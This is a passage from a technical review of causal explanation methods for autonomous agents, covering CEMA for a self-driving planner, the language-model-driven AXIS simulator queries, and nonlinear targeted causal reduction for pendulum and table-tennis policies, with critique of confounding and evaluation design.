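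CEMA also uses a regression weight where the theory uses a correlation, and the regression weight is largely insensitive to how common an event is. Suppose the car changes lanes in 90% of futures in which the car ahead brakes and in 10% of the others. If braking occurs in half of all futures, its correlation with changing lanes is 0.80, and if it occurs in a tenth of them, the correlation falls to 0.62. The logistic weight is 4.4 in both cases. This difference matters because how likely an event was strongly affects whether people call it a cause.

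### Four scenes, then twenty vehicles

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four simulated scenes with K = 100. The scenes come from the paper that introduced IGP2, along with its developers' explanations of what the car does in each:

- A vehicle cuts in ahead of the car and slows down, which suggests that it will turn right at the junction. The car changes lanes to avoid the delay.
- The car wants to turn right at a junction where it must give way. A vehicle from the left stops to let oncoming traffic pass before turning, and the car uses the gap.
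- At a roundabout, another vehicle moves to the right-hand lane, a sign that it will leave at the next exit. The car enters without waiting.
- A vehicle in a line of traffic stops to leave a gap, and the car merges early.

In each scene, CEMA's main reasons agreed with the developers' explanations. In the first scene, time to the goal was by far the most important reward component, and the other vehicle's slowing was a leading mechanistic cause. CEMA also gave consistent answers to different forms of the same question, such as "Why will you change lanes?" and "Why aren't you going straight?"

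This is a reasonable but small first test. The developers' explanations describe a planner they had built, in scenes they had already used to demonstrate it. The researchers did not compare CEMA with another automatic method, because they knew of none for driving that they could reproduce. They tried ChatGPT, but its answers were inconsistent and only sometimes correct.

They then made the scenes more crowded. The first scene now had 20 vehicles and two extra lanes, but the car still performed the same actions. This produced 180 features, most of which had no influence on the car, and CEMA still found the same causes as in the original scene. This is encouraging because a regression on 180 features and only 100 rollouts can easily pick up chance patterns. However, adding vehicles that the car can ignore is an easier test than adding vehicles that jointly influence its decision.

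CEMA also found the right causes from small numbers of rollouts. The team tested it on random subsets of 5 to 100 rollouts, drawing 50 subsets of each size. In another test, they raised the smoothing weight α from 0 to about 32, and the feature weights hardly changed. With three possible trajectories, an α of 32 changes a trajectory's probability from IGP2's 100% to 34%, or from 0% to 33%.

Gyevnar and colleagues interpret this as robustness to poor predictions. It suggests that CEMA can find what the car responds to without accurate forecasts of how often it happens. But according to the theory that CEMA implements, changing how likely events are should often change which of them people call the cause, so it is a mixed result that the weights hardly change.

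### What 254 people thought

In a first survey, 54 people watched short animations of a self-driving car and explained its behaviour in their own words. Their answers became HEADD (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions), a public dataset of 1,308 explanations covering 14 scenarios. Each explanation has at least five annotations of its causal content and trustworthiness. For the four test scenes, the researchers selected 25 of the best explanations per scene.

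In a second survey, 200 people each saw two of the four scenes. For each scene, they rated ten explanations on a five-point scale. These came from a pool of five explanations by CEMA and 25 by people. Half of the participants saw CEMA's explanations in bold, with a note that the car had generated them.

CEMA's explanations averaged about 3.31. Human explanations scored 0.16 points lower, which the paper reports as not significant (p = 0.21). That p-value is a little odd, since a difference of 0.16 with the reported standard error of 0.08 would normally give about 0.05. When CEMA's explanations were not in bold, the human ones scored 0.22 points lower, which was significant. Both gaps are small compared with the differences between individual explanations, whose average ratings in the first scene ranged from 1.80 to 4.11.

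The survey also measured trust in self-driving cars. A random half of the participants answered nine questions about trust before reading any explanations, and the others answered them afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group, a significant but very small difference. Agreement that the decisions of self-driving cars are predictable was 3.10 in the first group and 3.33 in the second, while agreement that the cars are reliable was nearly the same, at 2.30 and 2.32. In their comments, several participants said they would prefer a more cautious car.

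Everyone in the second group read explanations by both CEMA and people, so the difference cannot show which kind raised trust. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that CEMA's explanations may work better, because participants who rated them highly also trusted self-driving cars more, while ratings of human explanations showed no such link. But people who already trust these cars may simply like the explanations the cars give. A stronger test would give one group only CEMA's explanations and another only human ones.

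High ratings do not show that an explanation is correct or that it helps people predict what the car will do. The StarCraft II studies tested directly whether explanations helped people make predictions. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a successor to CEMA whose evaluation does include prediction, with a language model as the judge.

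### Sampling an action and forcing it

Gyevnar and colleagues model the teleological ranking on the average treatment effect in a randomised trial. But in CEMA's rollouts the planner, rather than chance, determines whether the car changes lanes, and the car may change lanes mostly when the traffic is bad.

A constructed example shows how much this can matter. In 100 rollouts, the car ahead brakes half the time. The self-driving car changes lanes with probability 0.9 if the car ahead brakes and 0.1 if it does not. The journey times are as follows:

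| | Car ahead brakes | Car ahead does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car changes lanes | 45 rollouts, 14 s each | 5 rollouts, 11 s each |
| Self-driving car stays in lane | 5 rollouts, 20 s each | 45 rollouts, 10 s each |

If we sort the rollouts by whether the car changed lanes, as CEMA does, the journey averages 13.7 seconds with a lane change and 11.0 seconds without one. So changing lanes looks 2.7 seconds slower, and the passenger would hear that it increases the time to the goal.

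Now suppose we force the action. The journey takes 12.5 seconds on average if the car changes lanes in all 100 rollouts and 15 seconds if it stays in its lane in all of them, so changing lanes is actually 2.5 seconds faster. The first comparison was misleading because braking is a confounder. It makes a lane change more likely and also makes the journey longer, so most of the rollouts with a lane change also have a delay.

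A simulator does not prevent this error. CEMA's rollouts don't set any variable from outside, so sorting them by action is a form of seeing, applied to simulated data.

The theory behind CEMA already includes this step. In their *Supplementary Information*, Quillien and Lucas give a general version of the effect size model in which every imagined world has a twin. The twin is identical except that an intervention sets the candidate cause C to a new random value, and everything downstream of C changes accordingly. If ΔC and ΔE are the differences in the cause and the effect between a world and its twin, the causal score is

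k = average of (ΔE / ΔC) × (σ_C / σ_E)

where σ_C and σ_E are the standard deviations of the cause and the effect across the imagined worlds. For the lane change and the journey time, this score is −0.48, which correctly indicates a shorter journey. The plain correlation is +0.52. Quillien and Lucas allow the correlation as a shortcut only when the effect cannot influence the cause and nothing influences both.

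CEMA could apply the full version by simulating each future twice, once with the lane change and once without, using the same random draws for the other vehicles both times. This would require only the ability to override the planner inside the simulator, not a causal graph.

The published algorithm never overrides the planner. The smoothing varies only the other vehicles' behaviour, so any variation in the car's own action comes from the planner. Whether that variation creates a bias depends on why the planner's choices vary.

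Some of the variation may be exploration, since a tree search also tries actions that look less promising. After each simulation, the search passes the reward back to the actions that led to it, which IGP2's documentation page *Overwriting MCTS* calls backpropagation. The Q-values for the first action therefore summarise earlier simulations and contain no information about the trajectories drawn for the current one. If the car's first action varies only because of exploration, comparing rollouts by that action is almost as good as comparing them after assigning the action at random.

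The rest of the variation would come from the car reacting to traffic. Gyevnar and colleagues do not report how much variation comes from each source, but some of CEMA's answers depend on the car reacting. In the merging scene, a passenger asks what would happen if the vehicle that stopped had gone straight on, and CEMA answers that the car would slow down and give way. The mechanistic ranking also depends on such reactions, because other vehicles' behaviour can help explain the car's action only if the car responds to it.

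CEMA limits the problem through its choice of τ. For the teleological ranking, it goes back only to the moment before the lane change. If the car ahead had already braked by then, every rollout includes the braking, so only the left-hand column of the table applies. The comparison correctly gives a saving of 6 seconds for that situation.

The bias can return if the braking has not happened yet. CEMA sets y to 1 if the lane change appears at any point in the rollout, so the y = 1 group includes rollouts in which the car waits, reacts to the braking and then changes lanes. In the first test scene, the passenger asks about a lane change that the car is only planning, and CEMA's answer mentions slowing that has not happened yet. Its answer about journey time still agreed with the developers' explanation, so there is no sign of a reversal like the one in the table. A comparison with forced actions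 would show whether the effect sizes are also right, but the paper does not include one.

Answers about safety may be more vulnerable. In the second scene, the passenger asks whether failing to give way could have caused a collision, and CEMA replies that it would not have. Suppose the other vehicle stops in 90 of 100 futures, and the planner drives on only in those 90. No collisions occur whether the car drives on or waits, so the difference is zero. Forcing the car to drive on in all 100 futures could cause up to ten collisions. CEMA's answer would be correct for a drive in which the other vehicle did stop, but badly wrong as a general statement about the risk of the manoeuvre, because the planner never drives on in the futures where a collision could happen.

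### Features that the lane change may have caused

The mechanistic ranking is less prone to confounding because the simulator draws each vehicle's goal and trajectory at random. In the constructed example, the car changes lanes in 90% of rollouts with braking and 10% of those without, and the difference of 80 percentage points is the true effect of braking. But CEMA measures many of the ranked features after the lane change has begun, so some of them may be effects of the lane change rather than causes.

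Relative speed is the clearest case. Suppose the vehicle ahead slows down in every rollout. If the car stays behind it, the car has to slow down too, so the two travel at about the same speed. If the car changes lanes, it keeps its speed, and the other vehicle becomes "slower than us". Relative speed then predicts the lane change almost perfectly, even though the lane change caused the difference in speed.

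In the first scene, when the passenger asks why changing lanes decreases the time to the goal, CEMA's answer is that the other vehicle will be slower than the car. This answer is reasonable because the passenger is asking about the benefits of the manoeuvre. However, the other vehicle's deceleration is much more defensible as a cause of the decision, and CEMA ranks that highly too.

Even features that describe only the other vehicle can depend on the car's action, because CEMA averages them until the end of the rollout. A rollout ends when the car reaches its destination, which may happen sooner after a lane change. Suppose the other vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² for 4 seconds and then holds its speed. Its average deceleration is 1 m/s² over an 8-second rollout but 0.5 m/s² over a 16-second one. If the threshold were between these values, CEMA would label the same behaviour "decelerating" in the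 short rollout and "maintaining speed" in the long one.

A later event can also predict the lane change without either causing the other. CEMA's explanation to the passenger is that the other vehicle will turn right, but a turn that has not happened yet cannot have caused the lane change. The other vehicle's hidden goal makes it slow down now and turn later, and the car responds to the slowing. The planner's forecast of the turn causes the lane change, but none of CEMA's features records it.

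IGP2 draws the other vehicles' trajectories at the start of each simulation, so a lane change cannot make another driver brake. This makes the traffic less realistic, because real drivers do brake when a car pulls in front of them, but it keeps CEMA from ranking a driver's reaction to the lane change as one of its causes. CEMA could make that mistake if it used a forward model in which drivers react to one another.

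Using only features from before the lane change would avoid most of these errors. The earlier part of each rollout nearly does this, but it ends when the real car changed lanes, and the simulated car may change lanes sooner. In the first scene, CEMA used features from this part to identify the other vehicle's cutting in as one of the causes. This is the best supported of the mechanistic causes that CEMA found in that scene.

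## AXIS: a language model that questions the simulator

AXIS (Agentic eXplanations via Interrogative Simulation) overrides the planner to make the car act differently, which CEMA's published algorithm never does. A language model receives the user's question in ordinary English and chooses what to test in a driving simulator, either making a vehicle behave differently or removing it. The model receives each result as text and writes an explanation after a few rounds.

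AXIS needs a simulator that approximates the road and the drivers' policies and lets an outside program override those policies. It does not need a causal graph or CEMA's hand-written list of features. Gyevnár and colleagues argue that most environments for training multi-agent reinforcement learning systems would meet the simulator requirements, but their experiments use only IGP2, the planner from the CEMA tests.

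### Turning traffic into text

A simulated drive is a long list of numbers, so AXIS first converts it into text. The text gives each vehicle's position and speed at every third time step, followed by a summary of its behaviour. In one example from Gyevnár and colleagues, the car follows its lane from step 0 to step 72, gives way until step 120 and then stops. At 20 steps a second, that is about six seconds of driving. After each simulation, the text also lists the components of the car's reward, such as 0.911 for time to the goal and −0.157 for steering.

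"Follow lane" and "give way" are macro actions, small programs that each have a condition for starting, a rule for steering and accelerating, and a condition for ending. A lane change, for example, can start when the neighbouring lane is free and ends once the car is in that lane. AXIS uses macro actions to describe what a vehicle did, and the language model uses them to specify what a vehicle should do in the simulator. The model can therefore simulate a driver who stops, but not one who brakes a little more gently, unless someone has written a macro action for that.

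The language model can send four types of query:

| Query | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| add | Puts a new vehicle at a given position, with a given goal | add([2, 68], [−3, 14]) |
| remove | Deletes a vehicle from the start of the simulation | remove(1) |
| whatif | Makes a vehicle carry out chosen macro actions from a given time step | whatif(1, [turn], 40) |
| what | Reports what a vehicle was doing at a given time step | what(1, 40) |

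The first three are interventions. A "what" query changes nothing, so it belongs to seeing rather than doing.

In each round, the language model must reply with a single query or the word DONE. If it sends a query, AXIS runs the simulation, adds the result to the conversation and asks for a provisional explanation. The loop ends when the model replies DONE or after ten rounds, and AXIS then asks for a final explanation based on the whole conversation. Most of the models stopped early, and the average was about five rounds. Llama 3.3-70B tended to use all ten.

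*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations* first appeared in 2025. In the version presented at a conference in May 2026, Gyevnár and colleagues call macro actions "options" and say more about the method's failures, but the main scores are the same.

### Four queries about one lane change

The published trace uses the first scene from the CEMA tests, in which vehicle 1 cuts in and slows down and the car (vehicle 0) changes lanes. Vehicle 2 is waiting at the junction. A user asks why vehicle 0 changed lanes, and the language model sends four queries:

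1. what(1, 40): Vehicle 1 was changing to the right lane. The model concludes that it was merging into the car's lane.
2. remove(1): Without vehicle 1, the car stays in its lane. The model concludes that the lane change was a response to vehicle 1.
3. whatif(0, [follow-lane], 40): The car has to stay in its lane, behind vehicle 1. The model concludes that this is less safe and less efficient.
4. what(2, 60): Vehicle 2 was giving way. The model concludes that it had no influence on the decision.

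The final explanation is that the car changed lanes because vehicle 1's earlier lane change blocked its path and slowed it down.

The second query supports the mechanistic part of this explanation, and the third supports the teleological part. The conclusion about vehicle 2 has much weaker support, because the model only observed what vehicle 2 was doing when it could have deleted vehicle 2 and rerun the scene. Deleting vehicle 1 removes both the cutting in and the slowing down, so the result can't show which of them mattered.

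### One run per query

Forcing the action removes the confounding that can distort CEMA's teleological ranking, because the traffic no longer affects whether the car changes lanes.

The drawback is that AXIS runs one simulation per query, whereas CEMA ran 100 in its main tests. Suppose someone reruns the three-variable lane-change example once, with a junction near and without the braking. The car stays in its lane in 70% of cases, which makes the braking look like the whole cause, but changes lanes anyway in the other 30%, which makes the braking look irrelevant. How much this matters for AXIS depends on how much IGP2's choices vary between runs, which the paper does not report.

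*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that avoids this problem when it looks for the step that made a language-model agent fail. The tool resamples that step under the agent's own policy and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. AXIS also doesn't hold the original drive's noise fixed when it reruns the simulation, as a strictly counterfactual answer would require. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) models that noise explicitly for controllers based on language models.

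The answer can also depend on the choice of query. In CEMA's merging scene, a vehicle stops to leave a gap and the car uses it. If the language model deletes that vehicle, the road is clear and the car will presumably merge anyway, which makes the vehicle look irrelevant. If the model instead forces the vehicle to drive on, the car has to wait, which shows that the vehicle's stopping was the cause. The same problem arises in the crossroads and roundabout scenes, where the car also moves because another driver gives it an opening. The published scores are not consistently lower in these three scenes, so the models may often have tried a suitable "whatif" query as well.

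*TalkToAgent* (2025), which uses language models to connect users with explanation tools for reinforcement learning, requires the user to specify the alternative behaviour. AXIS leaves this to the language model, so its explanations depend on what the model chooses to try. In two of the test scenes, another driver behaves irrationally. In one, the driver stops at a crossroads as if waiting to turn, then drives straight on and collides with the car. Gyevnár and colleagues found that the models never forced a driver to act irrationally and mostly left the erratic behaviour out of their explanations. The models seemed to assume that everyone follows the rules of the road.

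Three other scenes contain a vehicle that the car can't see at first but infers from what other drivers do. An "add" query could test this by placing a vehicle behind the building that blocks the view. The prompts warned that there might be hidden vehicles, but the models either missed them or assumed that every vehicle except the car was hidden. The language model's beliefs about traffic therefore partly determine which causes are considered, as an expert's arrows do in a causal graph. The log records which alternatives the model tried, but readers must think of the missing ones themselves.

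### Twenty-two questions about ten scenes

The evaluation covered ten driving scenes with up to five vehicles. Five scenes had ordinary driving, two had an irrational driver and three had a hidden vehicle. Each scene came with one to three questions, for a total of 22. Five language models wrote explanations: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3-70B and an OpenAI reasoning model (o4-mini according to the results, o1 according to the description of the method). Models with up to 7 billion parameters failed because they copied text from the prompt and proposed no meaningful interventions.

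As a baseline, each model also explained the scenes from the initial description alone, without the simulator. A sixth model, Claude 3.5, judged all the explanations. It rated correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing each explanation with the researchers' account of the scene. Its preference score, also from 1 to 5, combines ratings of detail, satisfaction, completeness and trust. It also used each explanation to predict the car's goal and next action, choosing from four options each time. With no explanation, it predicted 56% of the goals and 53% of the actions correctly, or roughly 12 out of 22 for both.

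In the table, the first number in each pair is the score without the simulator and the second is the score with AXIS.

| Model | Preference | Correctness, best round | Correctness with AXIS, all rounds | Goals (of 22) | Actions (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 3.22 | 13 → 16 | 13 → 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 3.30 | 11 → 16 | 13 → 10 |
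| Llama 3.3-70B | 2.81 → 2.36 | 3.14 → 3.59 | 3.17 | 10 → 14 | 6 → 14 |
| o4-mini | 3.19 → 3.15 | 3.59 → 4.23 | 3.85 | 12 → 15 | 13 → 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 3.66 | 11 → 11 | 13 → 11 |

Gyevnár and colleagues report that AXIS raised perceived correctness by at least 7.7% for every model and raised goal prediction accuracy by at least 23% for four of them. These are relative increases, and the goal prediction gains amount to three to five more correct answers out of 22. The correctness gains calculated from the published averages range from about 7% to 21%, with DeepSeek-R1 slightly below the stated minimum. GPT-4.1's gain of 0.23 points is smaller than the standard error of either of its two scores.

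The comparison also favours AXIS. The baseline produces one explanation per question, while AXIS produces one per round, and the researchers reported the round with the best combination of preference and correctness. The best of several attempts will tend to look good even if the simulator contributes nothing. An appendix to the first version gives averages over all rounds for each scene, and the "all rounds" column combines them, weighted by the number of questions. On this measure, three models still improve on their baselines, Llama barely improves, and DeepSeek-R1 gets slightly worse. (DeepSeek-V3's average is higher than its best-round score, which is possible because preference also affected the choice of round.) Averaging is arguably too harsh, since it includes early drafts. Neither column gives the score for the final explanation, which is the only one a passenger would see.

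Action prediction improved for two models and worsened for three. Llama had a large gain, from 6 to 14, but only because its explanations without the simulator had left the judge far worse off than no explanation at all. Preference rose clearly only for DeepSeek-V3.

The predictions also depended heavily on the scene. In one scene, where the car stops for a vehicle hidden behind a building, none of the baseline explanations led the judge to the right goal, but in another scene with a hidden vehicle, all of them did. With only ten scenes, a few between these extremes can decide the comparison.

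### A language model as the audience

Using a language model as judge made it practical to score every round of every conversation, but passengers may prefer different explanations. The judge often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, although AXIS's prompts had told the models to leave out raw data, and people may consider such details superfluous. The judge also made worse predictions when the reasoning models gave long explanations with many causes. Gyevnár and colleagues think these explanations confused the judge and suggest that they might confuse people too.

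Another judge might have given different results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied language models that explain their own behaviour, and used five other models to test whether the explanations helped with prediction. Explanations from specially trained models helped the weaker judges but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) added a study with human participants to check its language-model judge. AXIS has had no such check, and Gyevnár and colleagues list it as future work. So nobody yet knows whether AXIS helps passengers predict what a car will do or makes them trust the car too much.

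The correctness score is also limited because it measures agreement with the researchers' accounts. At least one of those accounts mistakenly describes the car changing lanes to the left in a scene where it moves right.

### Does the final text follow the simulations?

The algorithm does not check the final explanation against the simulation results. The language model's context includes the whole conversation, but the model can still write an explanation that the results don't support. In round seven, for example, Llama tended to query the simulator about a vehicle it had not tested before and then base its explanation on that result alone. Scores dropped in that round and mostly recovered in the next.

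DeepSeek-V3's explanation of the lane change cites two "counterfactual tests". In one, the car stayed in its lane and had to slow down a lot. In the other, vehicle 1 didn't merge and the car drove on smoothly. A program could check such claims against the log, but the paper doesn't report doing so. The judge couldn't check them either, because its prompt contained the scene, the researchers' account, the question and the explanation, but no simulation results. An explanation could therefore get full marks for naming the right cause even if the test it cited never took place.

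The closest thing to an ablation is the baseline without the simulator. In the lane-change scene, GPT-4.1 alone produced the explanation that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space, which is roughly the opposite of what happened. With AXIS, its explanation was that the car was avoiding being held up by vehicle 1. This suggests that simulation results can correct an explanation. But AXIS also gives the model several rounds of drafting and much more text to work with. A stricter test would keep the rounds but swap in simulation results from a different scene. If the scores stayed the same, the explanations could not have depended on the results.

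In an ablation of the scene description, Gyevnár and colleagues left out different combinations of the road layout, the vehicles' states and the macro actions, and calculated how much each contributed to correctness on average (its Shapley value). High-level macro actions helped both models they tested. The ablation gives little evidence about whether the explanations follow the simulations. Its three scenes also appear in the main evaluation.

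They also point out that DeepSeek-V3 used "remove" and "whatif" less than the other models and had the lowest correctness. But its correctness was also the lowest without the simulator, and its best-round score rose more than any other model's except o4-mini's. If anything, this counts against the idea that the interventions produced the gains.

Two related projects suggest more direct ways to test the link. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) tests whether a language model gets basic facts right, such as which actions are safe or optimal, using model checking, which computes exact answers from a formal model of the task. *DoVer* (2025) turns each hypothesis about why a team of language-model agents failed into an edit at the suspected step, then replays the run to see whether the outcome changes. AXIS could test its own final explanation in the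 same way, by turning the cause it names into one last query and checking whether the car still changes lanes.

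## Random changes to actions: explaining pendulum and table-tennis policies

AXIS tests a handful of alternatives to one decision. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) instead explains a trained policy's behaviour as a whole, including why it does well in some episodes and badly in others. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, such as trying to return one ball in table tennis. The method makes thousands of small random changes to the agent's actions and looks for a pattern in how the total reward changes.

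The method is called nonlinear targeted causal reduction. It is a reduction because a small causal model replaces a large one, and targeted because the small model only has to explain one chosen quantity, here the reward. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2023) introduced the linear version to explain scientific simulations. The nonlinear version appeared as a preprint in 2025 and at a machine-learning conference in April 2026.

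### Two maps and one summary cause

At each time step, the policy chooses an action A, and the program carries out A + δ, where δ is a small random number. If the action is a motor's torque, the motor pushes slightly harder or softer than the policy chose. The policy then observes the new state and responds as usual.

This is a shift intervention, which adds to a variable but leaves its normal causes in place. AXIS, by contrast, overrides the planner when it forces a car to stay in its lane. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* explains why shifts suit a system with many variables. Fixing a variable at a set value blocks the effects of earlier changes that would have passed through it, and this happens more often when there are more variables. Shifts let the effects of all the changes reach the target together.

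The method reduces each episode to two numbers. Y is the total reward, and Z is a learned summary of the states and actions, which serves as the only cause of Y. Two learned functions connect the episode to this summary:

- τ (tau) takes the states and actions of an episode and returns Z.
- ω (omega) takes the shifts and returns the amount by which they move Z.

The small model then has two equations, with a separate, normally distributed noise term in each:

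Z = ω(shifts) + noise

Y = αZ + β + noise

Suppose an episode has only two actions, chosen independently, and the reward is Y = 2A₁ − A₂ + noise. Then τ gives Z = 2A₁ − A₂, ω gives 2δ₁ − δ₂, and α is 1. Shifting both actions by 0.1 raises Z by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the expected reward also rises by 0.1. Doubling Z and halving α would give the same predictions, so the scale of Z is arbitrary.

The two maps have the same weights here, but they differ if one action affects the next. Suppose the second action also rises by 0.5 for each unit of the first. A shift in the first action still adds twice its size to the reward directly, but it now subtracts half its size through the second action. So ω becomes 1.5δ₁ − δ₂, and shifting both actions by 0.1 raises the expected reward by only 0.05. τ is still 2A₁ − A₂, because the recorded value of A₂ already includes the effect of A₁. So τ describes what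 good episodes look like, and ω describes which changes to the actions would improve them.

### When a summary counts as a cause

Many statistical methods can reduce an episode to one number. The case for calling Z a cause rests on interventional consistency, which compares two ways of predicting the effects of a set of shifts. The first is to run the policy with the shifts and calculate Z and Y from the resulting episodes. The second is to move Z by ω(shifts) in the small model and read off Z and Y without running the simulation. The reduction is exact if both methods give the same distribution of Z and Y for every allowed set of shifts.

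*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) argues that we can treat a high-level variable as a cause only when this kind of match holds. Without it, a statement like "raising temperature increases pressure" would have no clear meaning, since temperature summarises the motion of many molecules. The study of such matches between detailed and simple causal models is called causal abstraction.

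A match holds only for a particular set of interventions. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a model that replaces individual voters with the total vote of each group. The simple model works as long as nobody intervenes on a single voter, since it is unclear how the group totals should change to reflect that intervention. The allowed interventions on a policy are shifts to its actions, so consistency alone is little evidence of what would happen if someone changed the states directly.

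This kind of consistency also concerns distributions over many episodes, so it supports answers to interventional questions. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) uses a stricter condition, which requires the two models to agree for every setting of the noise. Answering a counterfactual question about one particular episode would need something like that condition.

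### Learning the maps and keeping them readable

Exact consistency is often impossible, so the program searches for the τ, ω, α and β that come closest. It minimises a consistency loss:

L = average over shifts of KL(simulated distribution of Y and Z ‖ small model's distribution of Y and Z)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. In the two-action example, an ω that ignored the second action would predict a rise of 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the loss would grow with the square of that gap. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* proves that the loss is never smaller than the corresponding error for Y alone, so lowering the loss also pushes the small model towards accurate predictions of the reward. But the loss is an average, so a reduction can fit typical shifts well and unusual ones badly.

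KL divergence is hard to compute for arbitrary distributions, so the program treats the simulated Y and Z as normally distributed, using only their means, variances and correlation. This works well for linear maps, but a flexible nonlinear τ can exploit this approximation by producing a Z that has the right mean and variance but several separate peaks.

Kekić and colleagues discourage this by adding a normality term to the loss. The program rescales Z to have mean 0 and variance 1, then measures the average gap between its cumulative distribution and the standard normal one. In tests on artificial models, the term helped most when the shifts were small compared with the system's own noise, and made little difference otherwise. The small-shift case matters here because shifts to a trained policy usually need to be small.

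A completely general τ would also be as hard to read as the policy itself. For the pendulum and table-tennis tasks, τ is therefore a sum of separate curves, one for each variable at each time step. Each curve is in turn a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions called Gaussian kernels:

contribution of value x = Σ wₖ exp(−(x − μₖ)² / 2σ²)

The centres μₖ and the width σ are set in advance, and the program learns only the weights wₖ. The result is a heat map for each variable, with time on one axis, the variable's value on the other, and colour showing how much that value at that time adds to or subtracts from Z. ω has the same form.

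Adding the curves together keeps τ readable, but it also means τ cannot capture interactions between variables. Even if a fast swing helps when the pendulum hangs low but hurts when it is near the top, τ gives a particular speed at a particular time step the same contribution wherever the pendulum is.

### A causal model with one arrow

The theory behind the method treats an episode as an SCM, with arrows among the states, actions and rewards. The user doesn't have to supply these arrows, and the program doesn't infer them. The learned model has a single arrow, from Z to Y, which is fixed in advance. Action influence models, by comparison, required a hand-drawn graph of the game.

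People still have to choose the target, the variables that can enter Z, and the variables to shift. They also have to make sure that the quantities used to compute Y don't influence those used to compute Z. In the pendulum task, for example, Kekić and colleagues shift the torque during the first 75 steps of a 200-step episode and count only the rewards after that.

They prove that an exact reduction is unique, apart from the scale and zero point of Z, under these assumptions:

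- Additive noise: each variable is a function of its causes plus a noise term, and a shift simply adds to that term.
- The noise in the states and actions is independent of the noise in the reward variables.
- The noise in the states and actions has a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero. The normal distribution meets this condition.
- Z has some effect on Y.
- The reduction is exact for every possible shift to every variable that enters Z.

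Additive noise matters because a shift then moves the noise distribution without changing its shape. Suppose two τ maps are both exact. Each must match the expected reward under every shift, so the difference between them averages to zero wherever the noise distribution is moved. These averages are a convolution of the noise density with the difference between the maps. A Fourier transform turns the convolution into a product, and the noise factor is never zero. The other factor must therefore be zero everywhere, so the two maps are the same.

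This proof does not show that an exact reduction exists. To show that, Kekić and colleagues make the stronger assumptions that the noise is jointly normal and that the target depends linearly on how far each state and action departs from the value its causes predict. The second assumption is strange for most control tasks. A pendulum's reward, for example, depends on its position, not on how far that position is from the predicted one. Kekić and colleagues leave guarantees for broader classes of models to future work.

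The theory is stronger for the linear method. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* proves that a linear system with normal noise has an exact one-cause reduction, provided nothing behind the target influences the candidate causes. A limited number of different shift patterns is enough to identify the reduction, with at least one for each shifted variable plus some unshifted runs. For nonlinear maps, Kekić and colleagues conjecture that infinitely many different maps can bring the consistency loss to zero if the shifts leave part of the range uncovered.

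### Tests with known answers

The linear method did well on simulations where the correct explanation is known from physics. In one, a ball starts on the left of a landscape with two dips and a hump between them, and friction brings it to rest in one of the dips. The program shifted the ball's velocity slightly at each step. The learned maps emphasised the time when the ball either crosses the hump or fails to, rather than the moments just before the end, when its position best predicts where it will stop. This is correct for a causal explanation, because a push at the hump can still change the outcome.

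In another simulation, springs connect four different masses, and the target is the speed of their centre of mass in a diagonal direction. The method found two separate causes, the horizontal and vertical motion of the whole system. It also gave each mass a weight in ω proportional to how heavy it was, as Newtonian mechanics requires.

Kekić and colleagues tested the nonlinear method on ten randomly generated causal models, each with nine candidate causes and one target. They used ten million different shift patterns for each model, with 1,024 samples per pattern. The consistency loss fell almost to zero, and both maps converged on the solution predicted by the theory.

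This shows that the training procedure can find the right reduction when one exists. However, the models came from the special class in which an exact reduction provably exists, all nine candidate causes received shifts, and the maps were large neural networks rather than the readable sums of kernels. None of these conditions holds for the pendulum or the robot.

### A pendulum that prefers one direction

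In the pendulum task, a motor has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the policy has to build momentum by swinging it back and forth. The reward is at most zero, with penalties for being away from the upright position, moving fast and using a lot of torque.

For one trained policy, the heat maps for τ showed two distinct groups of episodes. Pendulums that started at the lower right and swung clockwise tended to receive higher rewards than those that started at the lower left and swung anticlockwise. The task is symmetrical, so the difference must come from the policy. Average rewards confirmed the difference. In their conference slides, Kekić and colleagues report −28.01 for starts on the right and −30.38 for starts on the left, each with a standard error of 0.04.

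The program never shifted the starting position, but the simulator sets it at random. Comparing the two sides is therefore much like comparing two groups in a randomised trial, and the starting side does affect the reward. We can't tell from this comparison whether the policy is worse at swinging anticlockwise in general, because the starting side and the direction of swing vary together.

The linear method missed this pattern because it can only represent increases in a variable as always helping or always hurting. It therefore can't identify two different kinds of successful or unsuccessful swing.

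A second policy had a different fault, which showed up in ω. According to the map, more negative torque would increase the reward, especially later on. Kekić and colleagues looked at the episodes and found that the policy often failed to hold the pendulum upright. It let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction, then applied positive torque to swing it all the way round again. A little more negative torque at the top would have prevented the fall. The linear method also showed that negative torque would help.

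The causal evidence is more direct for the second policy because the program shifted the torque at random. An engineer could also easily test the diagnosis by adding a small negative torque near the top and checking whether the reward rises.

Explaining each policy took far more simulation than training it. In the preprint's experiments, Kekić and colleagues used 100,000 shift patterns for each policy and ran 100 episodes with each pattern. That is ten million episodes, or two billion time steps, compared with one million time steps of training.

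### Where a table-tennis robot misses

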